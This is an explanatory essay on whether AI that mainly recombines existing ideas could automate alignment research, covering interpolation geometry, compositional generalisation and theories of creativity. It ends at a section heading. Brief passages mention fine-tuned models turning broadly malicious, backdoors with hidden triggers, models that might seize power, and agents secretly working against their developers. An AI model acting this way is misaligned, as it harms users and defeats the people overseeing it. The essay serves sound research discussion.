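# Is recombination of existing knowledge enough to automate alignment research?

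## What does it mean to say that AI only recombines what is known?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. AI companies hope to give a growing share of this research to AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in August 2026 that the leading laboratories may eventually let AI agents automate it. The appeal is speed, because human researchers are scarce, and safety work that still depends on them will fall behind if AI accelerates the building of more powerful systems.

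A common objection to automating alignment research is that AI systems only recombine what people already know. The argument is that making a far more capable AI safe is an unsolved problem that will require new ideas, and that recombining old ones will not produce them. Whether this follows depends on what "recombining" means, what work alignment researchers do, and how much of that work an AI would have to take over.

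### How a language model learns

Most of the AI systems in question are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a neural network: a program with a vast number of adjustable connection strengths, or weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build one in stages. In pre-training they feed the network billions or trillions of examples. For a language model the exercise is to guess the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. When a guess is off, an algorithm nudges the weights so that the right token becomes slightly more probable. In symbols, the model gives a text of $T$ tokens the probability

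$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

and training pushes down the average of $-\log P$ over the training texts. Nothing in this formula rewards truth or originality. The best score goes to the model that most closely matches what people have already written.

Some people conclude from this that the model can only remix. Masley, in *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, describes regularly seeing popular posts that make this inference. Harper, in *I Downloaded the AI Murder Code*, quotes the journalist Heidi N Moore as saying that AI "can only mix information that has already been found". A related academic idea is the "stochastic parrot", a phrase that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors introduced in 2021 for a system that mimics text statistically without understanding it. People have since used the phrase in many ways, so *LLMs are not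 stochastic parrots* (2026) defines a strong version of the view and argues against it. In this version, statistics about which tokens occur together, plus surface patterns such as syntax, ultimately explain everything a model does.

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, put the limit more formally. They argue that AI cannot do a task that requires predictions outside the region that the training data span, causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not contain, or information from after the training data end. Their evidence is narrower than their claim. It comes from a single electrical experiment, which compared real measurements of a short circuit with measurements that a language model had made up, and making up realistic readings is quite different from coming up with a research idea.

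The inference from next-token training also leaves out the later stages of training. After pre-training, developers use methods such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when its answer to a maths problem is correct or its code works, whether or not anyone has written that solution before. Developers also train models to work through long chains of reasoning, and they connect models to tools, which turns them into agents that can write code, run it and read the output. An agent that runs a new experiment gets a result that was not in any model's training data.

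None of this refutes the sceptics, because the attempts that earn the reward still come from a network shaped by human text, and reinforcement may only make the model better at picking among combinations. But "it just imitates text" no longer accurately describes the training. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery that is frank about the limitations, concedes that strong versions of the "merely reproduces" view have become harder to maintain.

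### Copying, combining and inventing

People use "only recombines" to make several different accusations, the harshest of which is copying. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, contrasts two stories about language models, one in which they reason their way to new science and one in which they reproduce, recombine and re-emit other people's work without credit. Mossel treats a lemma as evidence for the second story if someone can find a near-duplicate in the training data, and for the first if nobody can. This is a fair test for copying but a poor one for recombination, because a new combination of old parts has no near-duplicate.

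New combinations can easily be new knowledge. Masley asked Claude how many restaurant avocado toasts would add up to the cost of renovating Union Station in Washington, DC. The answer was about half a billion, which presumably nobody had known before, and finding it only required dividing one price by another. Masley thinks people who deny that AI can create new *knowledge* really mean new *concepts*, and has some sympathy with that view because it is hard to imagine a current model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training data had hinted at them.

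A **building block** is a concept, method or component that people can reuse in new ideas. **Recombination** means making a new idea by combining existing building blocks. A **new building block** is a concept or component that is not a combination of existing ones.

The claim that AI only recombines what is known has no definite meaning until the speaker says how finely to divide ideas, and the speaker has to apply the same standard to people. The printing press is the usual example of recombination. Movable type, paper, ink and the wine press all existed before Johannes Gutenberg put them together in fifteenth-century Europe, and the combination still changed the world. But the water-based ink of the scribes does not cling well to metal type, so Gutenberg needed an oil-based one. Someone who counts "ink" as a single building block will call the press pure recombination, while someone who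 lists particular inks will count the oil-based ink as a new block. If the blocks are smaller still, such as oil and soot, the press is recombination again. With letters as the blocks, every paper in English is a recombination of the same twenty-six, which is true but uninformative.

Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face has a complaint that does not fit these definitions neatly. He grants that mastering the board game Go is impressive but thinks inventing such a game is harder, Fortune (2025) reports. In science the equivalent is asking a question nobody has thought or dared to ask, and Wolf calls current models "yes-men on servers". The van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning* makes a similar case: models can recombine ideas and search deeply for solutions to a defined problem, but struggle to revise the problem itself. However, a good question could consist of old concepts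 in an odd arrangement. If so, asking it requires no new concepts, and Wolf's complaint is that models lack the taste or nerve to arrange the old ones that way.

### What alignment researchers do

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research into three kinds, based on how people can tell whether it is good.

Empirical alignment research depends on experiments. For example, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models further on computer code with security holes. The models then became misaligned more broadly, giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. A typical task is to train a model, question it, count the bad answers, and then work out which of several explanations fits and what experiment would distinguish between them.

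*Formal* research depends on proofs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, and Paul Christiano and colleagues have tried to define mathematically what it would take to defend a model against one. Given such a definition, a researcher can try to prove that some class of models meets it, and others can check the proof line by line. But no proof can establish that the definition captures the danger people were worried about. Carlsmith counts this part of the work as conceptual. He describes it as usually the real contribution of such papers in the *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, from a visit to Anthropic in April 2025.

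Research is *conceptual* when neither experiment nor proof can settle the question and people have to evaluate the work mainly by thinking and arguing about it. For example, nobody can safely test whether a model that has behaved well in every test would still behave well with a real opportunity to seize power. Somebody has to build an argument, called a safety case, from the tests that people can run. Experiments therefore still matter for such arguments. As Carlsmith points out, before handing Bob a butcher's knife, one can be quite sure that he will not stab anyone.

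Carlsmith's categories concern how people check the work, not how original it is, so conceptual research doesn't necessarily require new concepts. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it would not count as conceptual research in this sense because it made predictions that astronomers could test. A safety case can count as conceptual research even if it mostly combines existing findings. Work can also change category over time. Early proposals for having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge were conceptual when they appeared, but became testable once models were good enough to debate.

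David Demitri Africa, in an account of research strategy, lists five properties that determine how quickly AI takes over a research task:

- whether people can cheaply verify the output
- how well specified the task is
- how fast and tight the feedback is
- how much training data exists for that type of work
- how many domains the task draws together

The list does not include whether the task needs a new concept, though a shortage of training data is a similar item. Implementing a method from a published paper scores well on most of the items, and alignment research involves a lot of this work.

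### What it would mean to automate it

At the lowest level of automation, AI assists people by summarising papers, suggesting experiments and writing code, and people decide how to use its output. At a higher level, AI does most of the tasks, while people choose directions, check results and step in when it gets stuck. This level includes automated alignment researchers (AARs), which are AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction. *Automation collapse* describes another arrangement at this level, in which people write the overall method for making an AI safe and language models fill in a great many details, such as an explanation of what each neuron in a network does. At the highest level, AI runs the whole process without people.

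Carlsmith also distinguishes an "alignment MVP" from "hand-off". An alignment MVP (for "minimum viable product", a term from software companies) is AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Hand-off is the point at which people no longer play any meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Reaching an alignment MVP does not imply hand-off, because people can keep checking the work of a system that is as good as they are. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines a plan that passes through several of these levels. Developers build agents that can do empirical work and confirm that the agents are not secretly working against them. They then use these agents to build stronger safety cases for each new generation, automating more of the research each time. Once agents outperform humans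 at every relevant task, people hand over primary responsibility for the research.

### The argument, step by step

With the terms in place, the objection looks like this:

1. AI systems mainly recombine building blocks that already exist.
2. Alignment research needs more than recombination. At some point somebody has to come up with a new building block.
3. Therefore AI cannot automate alignment research.

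As stated, the argument does not support its conclusion. If AI *mainly* recombines what is known, then it sometimes does something else, and doing so sometimes might be enough to automate alignment research. To conclude that AI "cannot" automate it, the sceptic needs to claim in step 1 that AI *only* recombines, which is much harder to defend.

Even if AI only recombines what is known, the argument rules out only full automation. If AI never produces a new building block and alignment needs a few of them, AI cannot run the whole process alone, but people could supply the missing concepts and leave the rest to AI. This is the weaker claim that AI could do most of the work but not all of it. How reassuring this is depends on how "most" is measured. If AI does nineteen of every twenty hours of work while the whole field waits for one idea, its share of the hours matters little. Carlsmith notes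 that some people regard conceptual research as basically the only kind that matters for alignment and others regard it as basically irrelevant, so the two camps would value the same partial automation very differently.

A single clear case of an AI producing a new building block would refute the "only" in step 1, but recombinations, however clever, would not. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) sets the standard at a new conceptual idea, on the order of Darwin's natural selection, that people could grasp once they heard it in words and then build on. Few human scientists meet that standard. A cleaner test would be to train a model only on texts from before some concept existed and see whether the model produces it. Carlsmith suggests training runs with an early cut-off date for a different purpose, testing forecasts,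 and warns that they are expensive.

The developers of the major commercial models do not release their training data, so outsiders cannot inspect it. Mossel therefore wants anyone who announces an AI discovery to publish the training code, a searchable copy of the data, the model itself and the full transcript of prompts and replies. Without the transcript, nobody can tell how much of the idea came from the person typing. Mossel names IBM's Granite models as an exception among commercial models, because their data, training procedure and model are all public.

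Assessing step 2 requires knowing how often past discoveries needed a new building block, and whether the open problems in alignment resemble those cases. The argument may also apply to people. A reader replying to Masley pointed out that Einstein and Jackson Pollock both had antecedents, and that negative numbers developed piecemeal over a long time. If human researchers also only recombine, at the chosen level of detail, then step 2 implies that they cannot do alignment research either. To avoid that conclusion, a sceptic has to identify something that people do and models do not.

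Researchers can test the conclusion more directly than either premise by giving AI agents real alignment problems, comparing their results with those of human experts, and seeing where the agents stall. If the agents stall because they lack a concept, that supports the sceptics' view. But they might equally stall because experiments take time or because nobody can tell which of their results to believe, and new concepts would not solve either problem.

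## Do trained models interpolate or extrapolate?

People who claim that AI only recombines existing knowledge often say that models interpolate between their training examples and fail when they have to extrapolate beyond them. Unlike "recombine", "interpolate" and "extrapolate" have standard mathematical definitions, so researchers can test this claim. Several have tested it on image classifiers, and under those definitions it is mostly wrong, because the models extrapolate nearly all the time and do it well. However, this is much weaker evidence of originality than it sounds.

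### The convex hull

The definition treats every example as a point in space. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a space with 784 dimensions. The **convex hull** of a set of points is the smallest region containing all of them and every straight line between them. For two points it is a line segment, and for three it is usually a triangle. A new point $x$ lies in the hull of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ if it is a weighted average of them:

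$$x = \lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_N x_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_N = 1$$

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use this as their test. In the geometric sense, a model **interpolates** when a new example lies inside the hull of its training data and **extrapolates** when the example lies outside. Everyday use is looser. There, interpolating means filling gaps between known results, which is close to what economists mean by it, and extrapolating means going beyond what is known. (Some machine-learning papers also say that a model interpolates when it fits its training data without error, which has nothing to do with hulls.)

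### Why almost every new example is outside

Suppose the training data are $N$ random numbers on a line. A new number from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the $N+1$ numbers. It falls outside the range of the training data if it is the smallest or the largest, which happens with probability $2/(N+1)$, or about 0.2% when $N$ is 1,000.

Now give each example $d$ independent coordinates. The chance that a new example falls within the range of the training data on every coordinate is

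$$\left(\frac{N-1}{N+1}\right)^d$$

With $N = 1{,}000$ and $d = 784$, this comes to about 21%, and with $d = 5{,}000$ to about 0.005%. The risk per coordinate is only 0.2%, but it accumulates over hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

Even these figures overstate the chance that a new point falls inside the hull. A point within range on every coordinate is inside a box around the hull, but the hull fills only part of that box. Any 1,000 points span at most 999 dimensions, so in a 5,000-dimensional space their hull has no volume and the true chance is zero. Real pixels are not independent, so this is an illustration, not an estimate for photographs.

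Balestriero and colleagues state a theorem for points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull behaves like this:

$$P(x \in \text{hull}) \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 2^{d/2}/d \\ 0 & \text{if } N < 2^{d/2}/d \end{cases}$$

The number of examples needed to keep interpolating therefore grows exponentially with the dimension. At $d = 100$ it is about 11 trillion, and at $d = 784$ it is about $10^{115}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

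The correct threshold is higher still. The formula comes from a 1988 theorem that answers a different question, how many random points it takes before one of them lands inside the hull of the rest. That happens long before the hull covers most of the ball. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) shows that for a new point to land inside the hull, it takes roughly $d^{d/2}$ examples in a ball and $2.139^d$ in a solid cube. At $d = 100$, that means about $10^{100}$ and $10^{33}$. The error doesn't weaken the 2021 paper's argument, because it made interpolation look easier than it is.

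### Experiments on artificial points and real images

Data can have a simple hidden structure and still be hard to interpolate. Photographs of a face turning from left to right, for example, contain thousands of pixel values, but only the angle of the face changes. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether such structure helps, using artificial data and 500,000 random trials. They compared points drawn from a bell-shaped cloud that filled all $d$ dimensions with points drawn from a single winding curve, where one number is enough to locate a point. Interpolation required exponentially more data as $d$ rose for both the cloud and the curve.

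Data that can be described with few numbers can still require extrapolation. A single number, the angle, locates any point on a circle, yet a new point on the circle never falls inside the polygon formed by the old ones, because the circle bulges outwards between them. Having few dimensions helps only when the points lie in a flat space. When the researchers confined the points to a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space, adding dimensions to the larger space did not make interpolation harder.

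Ruis reproduced all three results in a blog post with the same title as the paper. The post uses two to seven dimensions and, for the second and third results, far fewer trials than the paper. In two dimensions, ten training points give a new point a roughly even chance of falling inside the hull, while in seven dimensions it takes more than 250 training points.

Balestriero and colleagues tested real images from three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixel values each), CIFAR (small colour photographs, 3,072 values) and ImageNet (larger photographs, 150,528 values). They took up to 147 values per image, either by cropping the centre or by blurring and shrinking the whole picture. With both methods, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as the number of values grew, and became negligible well before the full number of pixels.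 The cropping result carries over to whole images because any image inside the hull on all its pixel values is also inside it on the cropped values alone.

They also tested whether interpolation might happen instead in learned features, the numbers that a network computes from an image before classifying it. They passed the images through ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features at random. For comparison, they also mixed the pixels using random weights.

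| Share of test images inside the hull | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained features | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR, trained features | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet, trained features | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| MNIST, random mixtures | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| CIFAR, random mixtures | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| ImageNet, random mixtures | 81% | 48% | 22% |

Training did not reliably bring images into the hull. At 30 dimensions, fewer ImageNet images fell inside the hull with trained features than with random mixtures, and the MNIST figures varied a lot between runs.

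### What follows from being outside

The result refutes a popular explanation of deep learning, that models do well because new examples fall between old ones. It also refutes the pessimistic claim that models fail on any example outside the convex hull of the training data. Nearly every new picture falls outside that hull, and image classifiers still classify many of them correctly.

The finding that new data usually fall outside the convex hull of the training data does not show that models form new concepts. An ordinary new photograph of a cat on a sofa is almost certainly outside the hull of any realistic photo collection, because its pixel values are not a weighted average of those in the other photographs. Nobody would call the photograph a new idea, or credit a program with one for labelling it "cat". Ruis makes a similar point about the mathematics, which is that the finding is no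 longer surprising once interpolation is defined as staying inside the hull.

People on both sides have read too much into the geometry. Kimuya and colleagues claim that language models cannot do tasks outside the hull. They place the ordinary version of Ohm's law, which relates voltage to current, "securely" inside because it is common in textbooks, and their own modified version outside because it combines several ideas in an unusual way. But they do not compute a hull. They use geometric notation to describe extrapolation in the everyday sense. Taken literally, their condition would rule out almost every task, including ones that models already do well.

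The essay *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025), by contrast, applies the 2021 result to the models behind chatbots, but the 2021 experiments covered only images and artificial points. This definition of interpolation is hard to apply to text because sentences can't be averaged directly. Researchers can average the vectors that a model uses to represent sentences, but then whether the model interpolates or extrapolates depends on which vectors they choose.

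### Objections to the 2021 paper

The main objection also rests on that dependence. On the circle, a new point can lie between two old ones by angle and still be outside their hull in the plane. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that the 2021 paper did the equivalent of measuring in the plane when it should have measured by angle.

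To find the right coordinates, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took the 128 numbers in the last layer before the output. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed these into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstructed approximations of the original 128. Bonnasse-Gahot then fed the reconstructions back into the classifier to check its accuracy. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve accuracy, and better classifiers needed fewer. In that smaller space, the vast majority of test images fell inside the convex hull of the training data.

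Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can hide extrapolation. They applied eight popular methods for plotting data in two dimensions to the corners of an eight-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the convex hull of the others. The plots lost this information and made the data look much more like interpolation. A plot that places a new example among old ones is therefore poor evidence of interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly addresses this concern, because it shows that the compressed version keeps the information the classifier uses.

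Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Deep Learning Generalization, Extrapolation, and Over-parameterization*, looked for such a space inside a larger ResNet and found none. All CIFAR-10 test images were outside the hull, even in a layer with only 64 dimensions. The two findings are compatible because Yousefzadeh used the network's own coordinates rather than nonlinearly transforming them with an autoencoder, which can change which points lie inside a hull. Bonnasse-Gahot's result does contradict the word "always" in the 2021 title, but only by making "interpolation" depend on the coordinates, much as "recombination" depends on how finely people divide ideas.

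A second objection is that points outside the hull can be very near it or very far from it. Yousefzadeh found that in pixel space the hull of the CIFAR-10 training images is 13,621 units across, and the farthest test image is about 3,500 units from it. That is too far to dismiss as noise, but random points in the same space are much farther away. Extrapolation of this sort also takes little ingenuity. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) cites a result on MNIST in which researchers reduced the images to 100 dimensions and predicted the right digit for more than 98.5% of test images using only the distance to each digit's hull.

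Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance also predicts mistakes better than hull membership does. The 16-number version allowed this comparison because about half of the test images were inside the hull. The classifier tended to label images correctly when they were close to a training example, even if they were outside the hull, and was more likely to mislabel isolated images inside it. This supports the sceptics' intuition that performance declines as inputs become less familiar, at least for small image classifiers.

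### Better definitions

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is the wrong measure, not that models are creative, and call for a geometric definition that tracks how well models handle new data. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* suggests a middle category, borrowed from research on human learning, for examples that are outside the hull but within the scope set by the training data, as the cat on the sofa would be.

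*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines extrapolation for text using all the models of a given type that match perfectly on the training data. It measures the largest disagreement between any two of them up to a distance $\delta$ from those data. The disagreement is zero at $\delta = 0$. If it stays small as $\delta$ grows, the training data and the type of model together determine the answer even on unfamiliar text. If it grows quickly, a model that gets the answer right does so by luck or by using something other than its training data.

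Cunningham (2025), in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, has a simpler model that separates two things which the hull lumps together. Someone who knows the price of an apple and the price of a pear can price a basket of forty apples and nine pears. That basket is far outside the hull of the two known examples, but working out its price is easy. The same person can't price a basket with a mango in it. In Cunningham's version, a question $q$ is a list of features, and the answer is a sum of unknown weights, one for each feature. With weights that are equally uncertain beforehand (variance $\sigma^2$) and unrelated to each other, the expected squared error is

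$$\sigma^2 \, \lVert q - \text{proj}(q) \rVert^2$$

where $\text{proj}(q)$ is the closest point to $q$ that the learner can build by adding and subtracting multiples of questions it has already seen. The error is zero for any such combination, however extreme. It appears only when the question has a component that no combination can supply, like the mango, which adds a dimension that the philosopher Toby Ord's term "hyperpolation" covers.

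This is only an analogy, because research ideas don't add up neatly the way prices do. But the boundary it gives, between new mixtures of familiar ingredients and new ingredients, is more useful than the convex hull. Cunningham also proposes that language models see more data than people but are worse at extrapolating from it, in the everyday sense of the word. This is an assumption of the theory that the derivation does not test.

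### New combinations of known parts

Tests of *compositional generalisation* directly measure whether models can combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) describes the usual design. Every part and rule in the test also appears in training, but the combinations don't. For example, a model learns to translate "jump twice after run" into RUN JUMP JUMP, and "run and turn left" into RUN LTURN. It then has to translate "jump twice and turn left".

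Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used invented functions that transform strings of text, so that the model could not have memorised the answers. The model first learned individual functions $f$ and $g$. Reinforcement learning then taught it to work out combinations $g(f(x))$ that it had not seen. It could also handle longer chains than any in its reinforcement training, and it could combine steps in a different task for which it had learned only the single steps. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these abilities.

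The model may already have been able to combine functions occasionally, with reinforcement only making it do so more often. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* tested this possibility with a small model whose entire pre-training distribution was known. The model learned chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then received a reward only for correct final answers. Afterwards it solved held-out problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. The original model did occasionally succeed, but too rarely for picking the best of its answers to be a practical substitute for reinforcement.

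How far the skill generalizes depends on the structure of the problem. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 16 from 2, 3 and 5 as 2 × (3 + 5). Models trained with reinforcement learning could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and puzzles whose solutions had a new structure. They learned shallow, balanced calculations first, and remained unreliable on those with most of the nesting on the right-hand side. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, trained models on these pairs, and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a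 model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%.

Other experiments found that knowing the parts is not enough to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to more than 69% accuracy on each, but the models almost always failed to generalise to problems that needed two of the skills together. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped only if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it could do every step separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with the findings of Yuan and colleagues, possibly because their model started with chains short enough to get right occasionally, whereas a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

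*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. One copy of a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. Another copy was trained on sequences of operations, such as inserting that 4, deleting the first item, inserting 5 at position 1, and reporting the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3]. Both copies trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and were tested on lengths up to 30. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and generally maintained or improved performance on single operations, while training on single operations barely helped with sequences. On tasks that split into branches and later merged them, the performance of the copy trained on single operations soon dropped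 to almost zero as problems grew, and the other copy also got much worse.

Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. If each step is 99% reliable and mistakes are independent, a chain of 30 steps succeeds only 74% of the time. Chaining steps also leads to intermediate states that rarely come up when a model practises one step at a time. An alignment experiment is also a long chain of dependent steps, so "only recombining" could be difficult in itself. However, the models tested were small, and He and colleagues deliberately excluded models already heavily trained in reasoning.

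Training helped little in either experiment when a problem called for something beyond the practised parts. He and colleagues tested the sequence-trained model on structures that require an extra operation, such as splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension, and found only small gains. Training directly on the new task worked much better, so the model could learn the operation from examples. In *OMEGA*, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where the problem needed a qualitatively different strategy. Both experiments measured the effect of a particular round of training. People already knew the operations and strategies which that training left out, so neither experiment tested whether a model could come up with a concept that nobody had thought of.

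## Is there a kind of new idea that recombination cannot reach?

Whether the printing press counts as a recombination depends on how finely one divides ideas. This problem of grain also affects whether recombination has limits. If the building blocks are letters, or the axioms and rules of inference in a formal proof, recombination can reach any idea that people can write down.

### One idea at three levels of detail

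*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learned to write programs from examples of inputs and outputs, starting with general-purpose list operations. When a piece of code kept recurring in its solutions, the system named it and added it to a library for later programs to use. It learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, used that to find the $n$th largest, and finally learned to sort a list of numbers into order.

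If a programming language has a built-in "sort" command, sorting takes a single block and there is nothing to combine. In DreamCoder's learned library, sorting is a combination of five function calls that, in effect, fetch the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. DreamCoder found this program in under ten minutes. Written in DreamCoder's original operations, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than $10^{72}$ years to find it.

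The difficulty of the search grows roughly as $b^d$, where $d$ is the length of the program and $b$ is the number of plausible choices at each step. With 20 choices, five steps give 3.2 million candidates, while 32 steps give about $4 \times 10^{41}$. The 32-step version is a recombination only in the sense that *Hamlet* is a recombination of letters, which shuffling would never produce. If the blocks are small enough, some arrangement of them nearly always yields the idea, so the disagreement is over whether a feasible search would find that arrangement and recognise it as good.

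### Hyperpolation

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), Toby Ord tries to define geometrically what it would mean to go beyond mixing. The convex hull contains every weighted average of the data points whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. Allowing negative weights as well, as long as the total is still one, gives the affine hull, which is the whole line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the data. Ord reserves "extrapolation" for points outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull. Predicting a value at a point outside both is **hyperpolation**.

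Suppose someone has measured the height of a surface at many points along the line $y = 1$, from $x = -2$ to $x = 2$, and found that the heights follow $\sqrt{x^2 + 1}$. Estimating the height at a new point between two measured ones is interpolation, and estimating it at $(5, 1)$ is extrapolation. Estimating it at $(0, 3)$ is hyperpolation, because every measurement has $y = 1$ and no weights that add up to one can turn ones into a three. At least three surfaces fit the measurements perfectly:

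| Surface | Height at (0, 3) |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{x^2 + 1}$, which ignores $y$ | 1 |
| $\sqrt{x^2 + y}$ | 1.73 |
| $\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$, a cone | 3 |

Ord prefers the cone because its formula is simpler than the slice's, being symmetrical and having no arbitrary constant. People make this inference when they see a lamp's curved patch of light on a wall and picture the cone of light filling the room. The data cannot determine which shape is right, so hyperpolation depends on a preference for simple explanations. Whether the cone counts as a recombination depends on how finely we divide ideas into parts. The cone is outside the space of the measurements, but its formula recombines familiar symbols, since it is the old formula with $y^2$ in place of 1.

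Ord uses this geometry to explain what AI lacked in 2024. Much human work remixes or exaggerates what came before, but some of it goes in a direction not found in earlier work, as Mendelian inheritance and quantum mechanics did. A generative model has to produce things that are good as well as new, so Ord treats it as having learned an implicit measure of quality from good examples. Quality is easiest to judge close to those examples, between them, or further along the lines they set, and hardest to judge off their subspace. Ord concludes that these models are limited in large part because they are weak at hyperpolation, and points to their apparent lack of new results in maths or science.

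That evidence is out of date. Even the historian Dan Cohen, who doubts that chatbots can ask new questions, noted in *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?* (2026) that AI had solved open mathematical problems. AI has solved harder ones since. These results don't refute Ord's thesis, though, because a new theorem can come from a new combination of known techniques.

The strict definition also fits creativity badly. A small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the affine hull of 3,073 such photographs is the entire space, unless they all lie in a smaller flat subspace. No new photograph could then count as hyperpolation, however original. If there are fewer photographs than dimensions, almost any ordinary new photograph would count. Balestriero and colleagues found a similar problem with the convex hull, since nearly every new image falls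 outside it. Ord suggests measuring along a curved surface on which natural data lie, but then whether an image counts as hyperpolation depends on which surface one picks.

Ord's own account of evolution weakens the claim that recombination cannot go beyond existing ideas. Random changes to the letters of DNA can specify a body unlike any before it, and the environment then tests whether it works. Writers can do the same with words, as William Burroughs did when he made poems from newspaper cuttings. Ord remarks that someone could explain Darwin's theory using only words from the King James Bible, although the theory goes well beyond the ideas in the Bible. It is therefore easy to specify a new idea but hard to know whether it is good. Ord's point about judging quality still stands, but it matters less where an experiment or a proof can show whether an idea is good.

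### Combining, exploring and transforming

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. *Exploratory* creativity stays within an accepted style or theory and looks for things that its rules allow but nobody has yet made. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules. For example, August Kekulé had to drop chemists' assumption that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms to arrive at the structure of benzene, which is a ring.

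Boden thought combining ideas was the hardest of her three kinds of creativity for a computer, though people who dismiss AI as recombination usually treat it as the easy part. Any program can generate combinations, but picking out the interesting ones requires the huge stock of knowledge and associations that an adult has, and no AI system had one in 2009. Language models have since absorbed much of it from their training texts.

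A recombining system can also explore, because the rules only define which combinations are legal, as a grammar does for sentences. Boden says that scientists spend nearly all their time on this kind of exploration. Such a system can transform the rules only if they are among the things it can rearrange. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, shows formally that transformation is itself exploration, through a space of possible rule sets. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, a 2025 survey, predicts that methods centred on recombination will give only combinational creativity, but it classifies the methods by mechanism and does not measure their limits. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) gives language models an explicit operation for changing the rules that define an acceptable solution.

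Boden resists merging exploration and transformation, because exploration leaves the original rules unchanged. But she concedes that there is no sharp line between them, since even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before. Wiggins adds that a transformation may add just one idea of no great value, while an exploration may find something important that was very hard to reach.

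Some famous transformations are very small changes when written down. In *Transformational Creativity in Science*, Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025) represent a science as a network of assumptions and prove that changing an axiom can disturb more of the network than changing anything that rests on it. This follows almost directly from how they define an axiom, but their examples are useful. In Euclid's geometry, a line has exactly one parallel through any point outside it. Replacing "exactly one" with "none" or "at least two" gives the non-Euclidean geometries. Any program that edits sentences could make that change. The hard part was taking the altered sentence seriously and working out what followed from it.

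Rearranging existing text cannot reveal a fact about the world that the text neither contains nor implies. In *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009), the economist Brian Arthur describes two sources of new building blocks for technology: combinations of old ones, and newly discovered phenomena that people learn to capture. Boden gives an example of the second, found by a machine. A team at the University of Sussex used evolutionary search to design oscillator circuits in real hardware and unintentionally produced a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. The result depended on accidents such as a soldering iron left plugged in, so a simulation that left out those details could not have produced it. An AI agent can make discoveries of this sort if it runs experiments, but not if it only rereads the literature.

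### Normal science and revolutions

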